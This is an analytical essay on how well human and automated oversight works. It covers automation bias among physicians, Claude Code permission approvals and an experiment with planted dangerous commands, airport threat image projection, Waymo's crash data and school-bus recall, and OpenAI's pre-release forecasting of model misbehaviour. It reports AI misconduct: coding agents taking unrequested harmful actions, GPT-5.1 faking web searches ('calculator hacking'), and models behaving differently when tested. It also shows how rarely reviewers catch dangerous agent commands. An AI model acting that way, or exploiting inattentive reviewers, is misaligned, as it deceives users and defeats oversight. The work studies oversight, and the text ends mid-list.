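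Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and support any proposed human oversight with empirical evidence. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

One objection is that people's ability to catch errors depends on the task. In a study described below, airport security officers found most of the prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them. Whether pharmacists can catch wrong doses depends on the pharmacists, the doses and the working conditions, so no general finding about people can settle it. Green's remedy allows for this, because an agency with good evidence about its reviewers could still rely on them.

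A weak reviewer is better than none if the agency would use the algorithm anyway and the reviewer seldom overrules correct output. This does not hold in the situation that worries Green, where the agency gets permission to use the algorithm only because it has promised a reviewer. A person can also hear an appeal, explain a decision and answer for it. These are separate reasons to keep people involved, but they are not evidence that review makes the output more accurate.

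Green's proposal has a gap because the evidence an agency presents before adoption is modelled assurance. Reviewers who did well in a two-week trial may do worse after a year of seeing mostly correct output. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green pointed out that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule. A trial with a light workload would not test reviewers under those conditions.

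### How often doctors catch planted errors

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, from research on aviation to software that supports medical decisions. Researchers usually measure this bias by planting errors in the output and counting how many the reviewers correct.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician read 18 messages from fictitious patients and edited a draft reply to each before "sending" it. Four drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient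 messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that, for each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the problem. All but one physician sent at least one reply with an error in it, according to Medical Economics.

Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four others per draft must therefore have changed the text but left the mistake in place. A clinic that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have counted these edits too. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. The study had no comparison group of physicians writing their own replies, who would also have made some mistakes.

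*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in how to use such models and evaluate their output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively.

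These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with good advice, it must have got about 62% right on the three with bad advice. Most physicians would then have reached the right diagnosis in those cases, but some of them had probably not seen the bad advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI advice.

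Experience helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
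|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Evidence that doctors perform better with an AI tool does not show that they catch its errors. Suppose the inexperienced radiologists would rate 70% of mammograms correctly on their own. With the AI, they would do better than that if more than about 83% of its suggestions were right, since 0.83 × 80% + 0.17 × 20% ≈ 70%. They would still be a poor safeguard, because they would correct only one in five of its mistakes.

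These percentages don't apply directly to a clinic. Experimenters made a fifth to a half of the outputs wrong, which may have made some reviewers more suspicious than they would be at work, where errors are rarer. But doctors may also have taken less care than they would at work, because no real patient was at risk.

### What a high approval rate shows

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, provide data on human review in daily use. Many ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users of its agent, Claude Code, stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the company calls approval fatigue. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic earlier reported that users approved 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure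 at 97%.

It is tempting to conclude from 97% that hardly anyone reads the requests. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's media and technology regulator, advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and cautiously notes that a low rate "may signal" rubber-stamping. The caution is right. Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are dangerous. Two very different reviewers could both approve 97% of them:

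| Reviewer | Dangerous requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 of 5 | 25 of 995 | 97% |
| Careless | 0 of 5 | 30 of 995 | 97% |

A perfect reviewer, who rejected the five dangerous requests and nothing else, would approve 99.5%. When dangerous requests are rare, the approval rate mostly reflects how people treat the harmless ones. IMDA also suggests tracking response times, but a quick approval is ambiguous too, because an experienced developer can recognise a routine command in a second. Both measures are easy to collect and can help a manager decide what to investigate, such as a sudden drop in one person's response times.

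Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably safe. It reports that users reject 3% of requests but 39% of plans, in which the agent proposes a whole course of action. The higher rate suggests that people read plans, but a user can reject a plan because they want something else, so 39% isn't a detection rate either. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, so users in those sessions see no requests to review unless they change the setting.

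To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run that command, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

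The two results also show that a human reviewer would add little to the automated check. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). A company that assumed the two controls were independent would expect people to catch 13.6% of the check's misses, their overall rejection rate, or about 16 commands. Requiring both approvals would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

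The rate for ordinary users may not be 13.6%. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a bad command, whereas developers on their own projects might be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the automated check the default. Its announcement gives no figures for how often the testers or the check wrongly stopped harmless commands. Without them, a high catch rate doesn't show that a check is useful, because one that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command.

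The company also used an AI model to grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is measured evidence, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

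### Changes that help reviewers

Training alone did not protect the physicians in Pakistan, and explanations from the AI may not help much either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had seen misleading output often kept their wrong answers or changed to worse ones, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. A fluent explanation of a wrong answer does not give the reviewer an independent fact to check it against.

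Giving physicians a second opinion on an AI's advice improved their diagnostic reasoning in the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 physicians, all trained in AI, evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and the advice on three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three language models of different families, shown with a red, amber or green light. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

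The gain is real, but its size is uncertain, and the planted errors may have made it larger. The researchers inserted those errors by hand, so the three other models had no particular reason to share them. When a model makes its own mistake because a case is unusual, other models may well make the same mistake and show a green light.

An organisation could also use a second model as the reviewer, but it would have to test that reviewer too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI judges on clinical notes written from recorded or scripted consultations. Given a correct note and a copy with one error, a judge scoring each note as a whole identified the faulty copy about 90% of the time if something had been added or altered, but only 59% of the time if something was missing. Guessing would give 50%. On one set of notes, a method that first listed the facts in the consultation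 and then looked for each one in the note raised the figure for omissions from 57% to 79%. But with false alarms kept to a tolerable rate, the study's best method caught little more than a third of the notes with an omission. Human reviewers might also benefit from a list of facts to look for, but the study did not test this.

### Threat image projection in airports

Airports have measured reviewers on live work for more than 20 years. Threat image projection software inserts pictures of fictional weapons and bombs into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags and records whether the security screener notices them. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce it in June 2000. Britain has a regulated system for cabin baggage, and the contractor QinetiQ creates and manages the images, according to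 its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

The software typically adds a fictional threat to the images of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the image again without it. Otherwise, staff search the bag. The hit rate is the share of fictional threats that a screener detects. Projection also counters people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear. Without it, a screener might go years without seeing a bomb.

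Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), tested whether screeners' hit rates on fictional threats are related to how well they detect real ones. They analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also used nearly 1,200 of the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of these items. An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's hit rate on fictional threats was associated with almost 50% higher odds of success in a covert test.

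So human review can work, even for rare events. Unlike most people who approve AI output, screeners are selected, trained and certified for the task, and they get regular feedback on whether they were right. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that EU rules also limit them to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. The coding testers, by contrast, had other work to do, and after 50 requests they caught one in 20 dangerous commands.

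The hit rate is better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they catch. It was higher than the 79% in covert tests, probably because some projected threats are too easy to spot. A projected bomb may appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe or lie at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine images from a large European airport. Poor alignment made threats easier to spot, and nearly one image in six had this flaw. They estimate that without it, screeners would have missed 12.8% of the projected threats instead of 11.7%. The difference is small, so the fake-looking images do not explain most detections.

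Scoring one person reliably also takes many trials. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for an individual, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 threats on average. Hit rates rose over the four years, perhaps because the screeners improved or came to recognise the pictures. As they rose, more threats were needed, because most scores were close to the maximum and hardly differed.

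### Planting errors in AI review

The pharmacy could apply the same method by adding wrong dosing answers to the pharmacist's queue and recording how many the pharmacist blocks. It would first need to make sure that no planted answer reaches a customer, even if the pharmacist approves it. Unlike a fictional gun, which exists only on the screen, a fictional dose or welfare application could end up in somebody's records, the organisation's statistics or the data used to train the next model. The software therefore has to label each planted case and remove it everywhere afterwards.

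The planted errors must also resemble those the AI makes. The European airport used two libraries of about 1,000 threat images each and replaced at least 10% of the images every year. A pharmacy could build its library from past mistakes and update it whenever the supplier changed the model, but it couldn't plant kinds of error that nobody had discovered yet. The method also works better for decisions where experts can agree on the answer, such as whether a dose is wrong. In Amsterdam, the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation, so a reviewer who disagreed with a planted answer might have been right.

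Airports handle enough volume to collect test results quickly. A caseworker who reviewed 20 cases a day, 3% of them planted, would take about eight months to reach 100 planted cases. A team of ten would take little more than three weeks, so an organisation can estimate a team's catch rate long before it can compare the members fairly. The testing takes about 3% of reviewers' time, plus the expert time needed to write and check the planted cases.

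A high catch rate means little if reviewers achieve it by rejecting everything. Buser and colleagues could not calculate false alarms because the airport's system did not separate them from bags that broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. An AI review team could estimate its false alarms by asking a second expert to examine a sample of rejected outputs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) includes both safe and unsafe requests in an experiment on approving agents' actions, with 80 volunteers making 960 decisions. The experiment compares four screen designs, two of which show the same facts in different layouts. An organisation could run a similar experiment to find out whether a better layout would help its reviewers before blaming them for errors they miss.

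Planting errors to test reviewers also changes how they work. Reviewers who know that 3% of cases contain a planted error will probably look harder. That helps while the programme runs, but the measured catch rate may no longer apply after it stops. Airport screeners may also assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that their suspicion did not come from a fictional threat. For this reason, and because projecting fictional threats tests only the X-ray task, Buser and colleagues advise airports to keep running covert tests as well.

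Staff should know that the programme exists and what their employer will do with the results, but not which cases are planted. In the EU, a screener whose hit rate falls below a threshold must take extra training, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores. Penalties are hard to justify when a score is based on a few dozen cases. They could also push reviewers to reject correct output, which would make patients or applicants wait. A low score may not be the reviewer's fault, either. If the pharmacist has 20 seconds for each answer, the pharmacy needs to shorten the queue rather than retrain the pharmacist.

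## Waymo: a safety case checked against road data

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Before it releases new software, it uses tests and simulations to decide whether the cars are safe enough, and afterwards it publishes how often they crash. Its cars crash far less often than human drivers in the same places. But crash data do not cover everything a car has to do safely. In autumn 2025 a software update made some of Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses, and a year later the regulator was still trying to find out whether the repair had worked.

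### The argument before release

The main claim in Waymo's safety case is "absence of unreasonable risk". According to Waymo's safety data page, staff support this claim by dividing up the possible hazards, setting acceptance criteria for them, and checking each new combination of software and hardware against those criteria before release. Waymo calls this process its safety framework. The safety case examines whether the process is sound.

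*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the part of the process that tests how well the software avoids collisions. Staff first assemble traffic situations for the area where the cars will drive. One might be a van pulling out of a side street. Staff then run the candidate software through each situation in simulation, score the outcome for collisions and serious injuries, and compare the combined results with the acceptance criteria. Waymo also compares its software with a model of a human driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard. This is a stricter standard than average human driving, which includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone.

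In another study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The first result is less impressive because software that keeps to the speed limit and cannot be drunk will not start a crash caused by speeding or drink. Reconstructions of human crashes also cannot show new kinds of crash that only a self-driving car would cause.

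All of this is modelled assurance. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring after release as a way to check whether the cars meet "the metrics on which the readiness review and approval were based". A safety case needs this comparison, but outsiders can't make it because Waymo's data page compares the cars with human drivers and does not give a crash rate that the company predicted before a release.

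Waymo says it bases its claim that a release is "safe enough" on its safety framework and safety case, and later uses crash data to check the process behind that claim. A low crash rate is good evidence that the process works overall, but it can't show whether the acceptance criteria would have stopped a bad release.

### Three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.01 crashes per million miles that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. These rates are rounded, but Waymo also reports the difference as 55 fewer crashes, or 94.82%. If *E* is the number of crashes expected at the human rate, then

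0.9482 × *E* = 55, so *E* ≈ 58.

Waymo's cars therefore had 58 − 55 = 3 such crashes. The same method gives the count for each area.

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Human rate per million miles | Crashes expected at that rate | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.10 | 9 | 1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.39 | 32 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 4 | 0 |
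| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.21 | 58 | 3 |

With only three crashes, chance could have affected the count considerably. Waymo calculates exact confidence intervals from the Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare, independent events vary. Here, the 95% interval for the true average runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the true average were 0.6, there would be a 2.5% chance of three or more crashes; if it were 8.8, there would be the same chance of three or fewer. Dividing both ends of the interval by 58 gives 1% and 15%, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

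The evidence for single cities is weaker. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had no serious crashes about 15% of the time.

Less severe crashes are more common, so the results for them are firmer. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (about 183, where human drivers would have had about 1,024) and 82% fewer that set off an airbag in any vehicle. The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where 404 were expected. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes where 169 were expected, and these made up nearly half of all its injury crashes. The published totals do not separate rear-end crashes in which a Waymo hit the car in front from those in which another vehicle hit the Waymo from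 behind.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human rate comes from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has the same record as each of them, but would look twice as bad against a rate of one crash per 200 miles. For the whole United States, Waymo puts the two rates at 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles. Because this baseline counts crashes, comparing a robotaxi fleet's record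 with it would make the robotaxis look worse than they are.

Waymo then adjusts for location, because its cars spend more time in some neighbourhoods than others. Imagine a city where human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is

0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8.

If robotaxis do 70% of their driving downtown, the fair comparison is

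0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8.

A robotaxi fleet with a rate of 3 would be slightly worse than the city average but 38% better than people driving in the same places. The adjustment is reasonable but can change the result a lot, so it matters that Waymo publishes the mileage and crash data other researchers need to repeat it.

People do not report every crash to the police, but Waymo must report even minor ones to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would fall from 82% to about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which an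 airbag deploys, because it has no good estimate of how many go unreported. If some do, the comparison slightly understates Waymo's advantage.

Waymo still cannot adjust for the time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages, although crash rates are higher late at night. The benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and people in old cars. That makes it the right comparison for judging how road safety changes when robotaxis replace average driving. It doesn't show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver, which is the comparison the company makes in simulation.

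Waymo's method of counting crashes could also understate harm. A crash counts as serious only if the police report describes it that way, and Waymo marks the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If three of the unknown cases were serious, the advantage would fall from 95% to 90%. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when two other cars collide while avoiding a robotaxi that has stopped in an odd place. Police data on human drivers have the same gap, but if robotaxis cause more of these crashes than people do, the comparison wouldn't show the difference.

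None of these problems looks large enough to overturn the main result. The serious-injury benchmark would have to be about 19 times too high for Waymo's cars to be no safer than human drivers, or more than six times too high at the unfavourable end of the confidence interval.

Outside checks support this conclusion, though few are fully independent. Waymo's own researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers. One of them, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers. An earlier comparison at 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes, so the estimate has barely changed while the mileage has grown nearly fortyfold.

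The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a different measure, liability claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results over 25.3 million miles as 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The reductions were almost as large compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, at 86% and 90%, so the age of the comparison cars explains little of the gap.

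*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the benchmark problem by not using mileage. It compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. If robotaxis are best at avoiding crashes at junctions, those crashes should make up a smaller share of their total than of human drivers' total, and the results suggest they do. This method can't show whether robotaxis' total number of crashes is low.

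### What the mileage can show about deaths

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans were then dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the distance needed without a single death is

3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

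Waymo has now driven almost exactly this far, but news reports from 2025 describe at least two fatal crashes involving its cars. In January, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the rider and drove off. The Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in either crash, but both count in this kind of comparison because human death rates also include crashes involving drivers who were not at fault.

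With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's death rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, twice the human figure of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo would have to reach about 580 million miles without another death to bring the bound down to that figure. The mileage therefore doesn't yet show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer or more deaths per mile than human drivers.

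Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to test this and does not publish deaths separately. It includes them in its count of serious crashes, so at most three crashes up to June 2026 were fatal under its counting rules. The national death rate is also only a rough comparison, because it includes rural roads and freeways, and Waymo advises against comparing its cars with national averages. The large reduction in serious injuries is a reason to expect fewer deaths too, but that inference could be wrong if a fault caused rare but very violent crashes.

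The total also combines many versions of the software. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. The release that caused the trouble with school buses was in wide use for about eight weeks, or roughly 16 million miles. At Waymo's usual rate, that distance would produce about 0.2 serious crashes. If the release had tripled the rate, the most likely number would still have been zero. Crash data can't establish the safety of a single release before the next one replaces it, so Waymo has to rely on its tests and on events more common than crashes.

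### Why the cars passed school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to NHTSA, Waymo attributes its cars' failure to stay stopped for school buses to an interaction between two parts of their software. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' movements. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on.

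Neither part was obviously dangerous on its own. Separate tests might have shown that the prediction software had improved and that the other feature made cars leave room for buses. Finding the fault before release would have required a simulation in which a car stopped for a school bus and then had to stay stopped. The recall report doesn't mention whether Waymo's tests included one.

| Date | Event |
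|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo puts the August release into wide use |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph, then passes a school bus |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an evaluation after a media report from Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo's field safety committee decides on an urgent software fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
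| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo in Austin passes a bus on the advice of a remote worker |
| 25 March | Another Waymo passes a bus in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall was adequate |

Waymo's monitoring caught the first event, which did not lead to a citation. In October its engineers noticed that such events were becoming more common and found the cause. This is a good example of measured assurance, because staff observed the behaviour itself without having to wait for a crash. But the public evidence came largely from schools. AJC (2025) obtained video of six incidents in Atlanta, in which cars crossed a double yellow line at least three times to get around a bus. The Austin school district documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo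 Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

No one was hit in the incidents covered by the recall, so none of them appears in the crash comparison. A car that drives past a stopped school bus usually hits nobody because no child is in its path. If one pass in 10,000 ended in a collision, a fleet could illegally pass stopped school buses for years before the danger showed in its crash rate.

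### Did the remedy work?

Waymo believed its November update made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Officials had doubts within weeks. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it had developed a suitable fix and would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The Austin school district wanted Waymo to stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off.

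The early evidence against the fix varied in strength. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the district's lawyer was alarmed that five of the 19 violations came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo had reassured the district about software updates. But Waymo only began installing the fix that day, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. The Washington Times (2025) reports at least three incidents after 17 November, when the installation was complete, and these are stronger evidence against the fix.

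A later incident shows that the cars can still fail even when a repair works. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January in Austin, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

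The car had stopped correctly and sent the right question to a remote worker, who was supposed to resolve the car's uncertainty. That human control failed, which is not the fault described in the recall. Improving the driving software further would not fix this unless the car could proceed without remote help or reject an answer that contradicted its camera images. The NTSB's facts are preliminary, and it has not determined a probable cause. It has since added the 25 March incident to the investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, thinks the recall did not fully address the problem and expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

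NHTSA's query of 6 November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency found that most of the incidents identified in its earlier evaluation happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo reported the fix complete. It will now examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

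Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, but that period was also longer, so the weekly rate may have fallen or risen. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 36 school weeks passed between then and the query. If NHTSA had identified 20 incidents from the first period and 30 from the second, three in five would have come after the fix, but the weekly number would have fallen from about 2.2 to 0.8. With 20 and 100, the weekly number would have risen. Outsiders cannot tell which example is closer to the truth, because NHTSA treats the totals as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes. The later incidents do show that the fix did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses.

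Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation and act on it. The lack of citations is probably some evidence of improvement in Austin, where the bus in the January incident had cameras to photograph passing cars, but it is much weaker evidence in districts without such cameras. Citation counts also vary by source. Waymo's recall report lists 12 that it linked to the software fault, while the Austin district had issued 20 by 5 December.

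A better measure would be the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the car stays stopped until the signals are off. Waymo's monitoring picks up at least some of the failures, and the company could publish them along with the number of encounters. It would also have to set a threshold. The law requires drivers to stop every time. Being better than human drivers, as Waymo claims to be, is a much lower standard, and a robotaxi fleet could do far better than human drivers while still breaking the law every week. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus, three before the Waymo had asked for advice.

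### When many cars ask for help at once

A remote worker can also fail by being too busy to answer. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo said a few days later that its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for an answer.

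Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 30 remote workers, each of whom takes 30 seconds to answer a request for help. They can answer 3,600 requests an hour. On a normal day each car sends one request an hour, so the workers are busy less than a third of the time. In a power cut, each moving car sends six an hour. Requests then arrive faster than the workers can answer them, and the queue grows until about 400 cars are stuck. The other 600 cars send 600 × 6 = 3,600 requests an hour, which is as many as the workers can answer, so the queue stops growing. Each car that requests help then waits nearly seven minutes.

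In a power cut, all the cars need help at once for the same reason. A company that looked only at average demand would miss this and conclude that it had more than three times the staff it needed. It would be assuming that cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons, which is the same kind of mistake as treating controls as independent.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. The requests were a reasonable precaution with a few dozen cars, but had become a cause of congestion as the fleet grew. The company also planned to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less help. That should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes a human check, so Waymo would need to measure how safely the cars cross on their own as well as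 how long they wait. It could test its staffing by sending remote workers a sudden burst of simulated requests and timing the answers.

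## OpenAI: forecasts of model misbehaviour compared with production

Unlike Waymo, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published forecasts for its new releases alongside what happened in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a new model will misbehave by giving it real messages that people sent to the previous model. After release, OpenAI measured the same kinds of misbehaviour in production, meaning customers' actual use. The method usually predicted whether a problem would become much more or less common. But on the main registered test it did no better than assuming that nothing would change, and its worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

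### Why ordinary safety tests reveal little about frequency

Before a release, developers usually test safety with prompts that staff have written, generated with a model or chosen for their difficulty. These tests show how a model behaves in difficult situations, including rare ones, but they are a poor guide to how often it will misbehave in ordinary use.

One reason tests miss faults is that testers can only write prompts for faults they have thought of. GPT-5.1, in use from November 2025, had a fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Testers are unlikely to write a test for this before they have seen it happen.

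Difficult prompts also distort the rate. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests consist of real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. The published results for GPT-5.4 allow a comparison with production:

| Disallowed content | Failures on hard prompts | Failures in production | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | About 60 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | About 330 |
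| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | About 1,200 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 0.011% | None |
| Extremism | 0% | 0.005% | None |

No fixed factor converts the rate on the hard prompts into the rate in production. The categories also rank differently, with sexual content the most common of the five in production but third on the hard prompts. The tests found no extremist content from any of the four models OpenAI compared, although all four generated some in production.

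The third problem is evaluation awareness, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

### The five steps of deployment simulation

Deployment simulation replaces the invented or selected prompts with a random sample of what users wrote.

1. Staff draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
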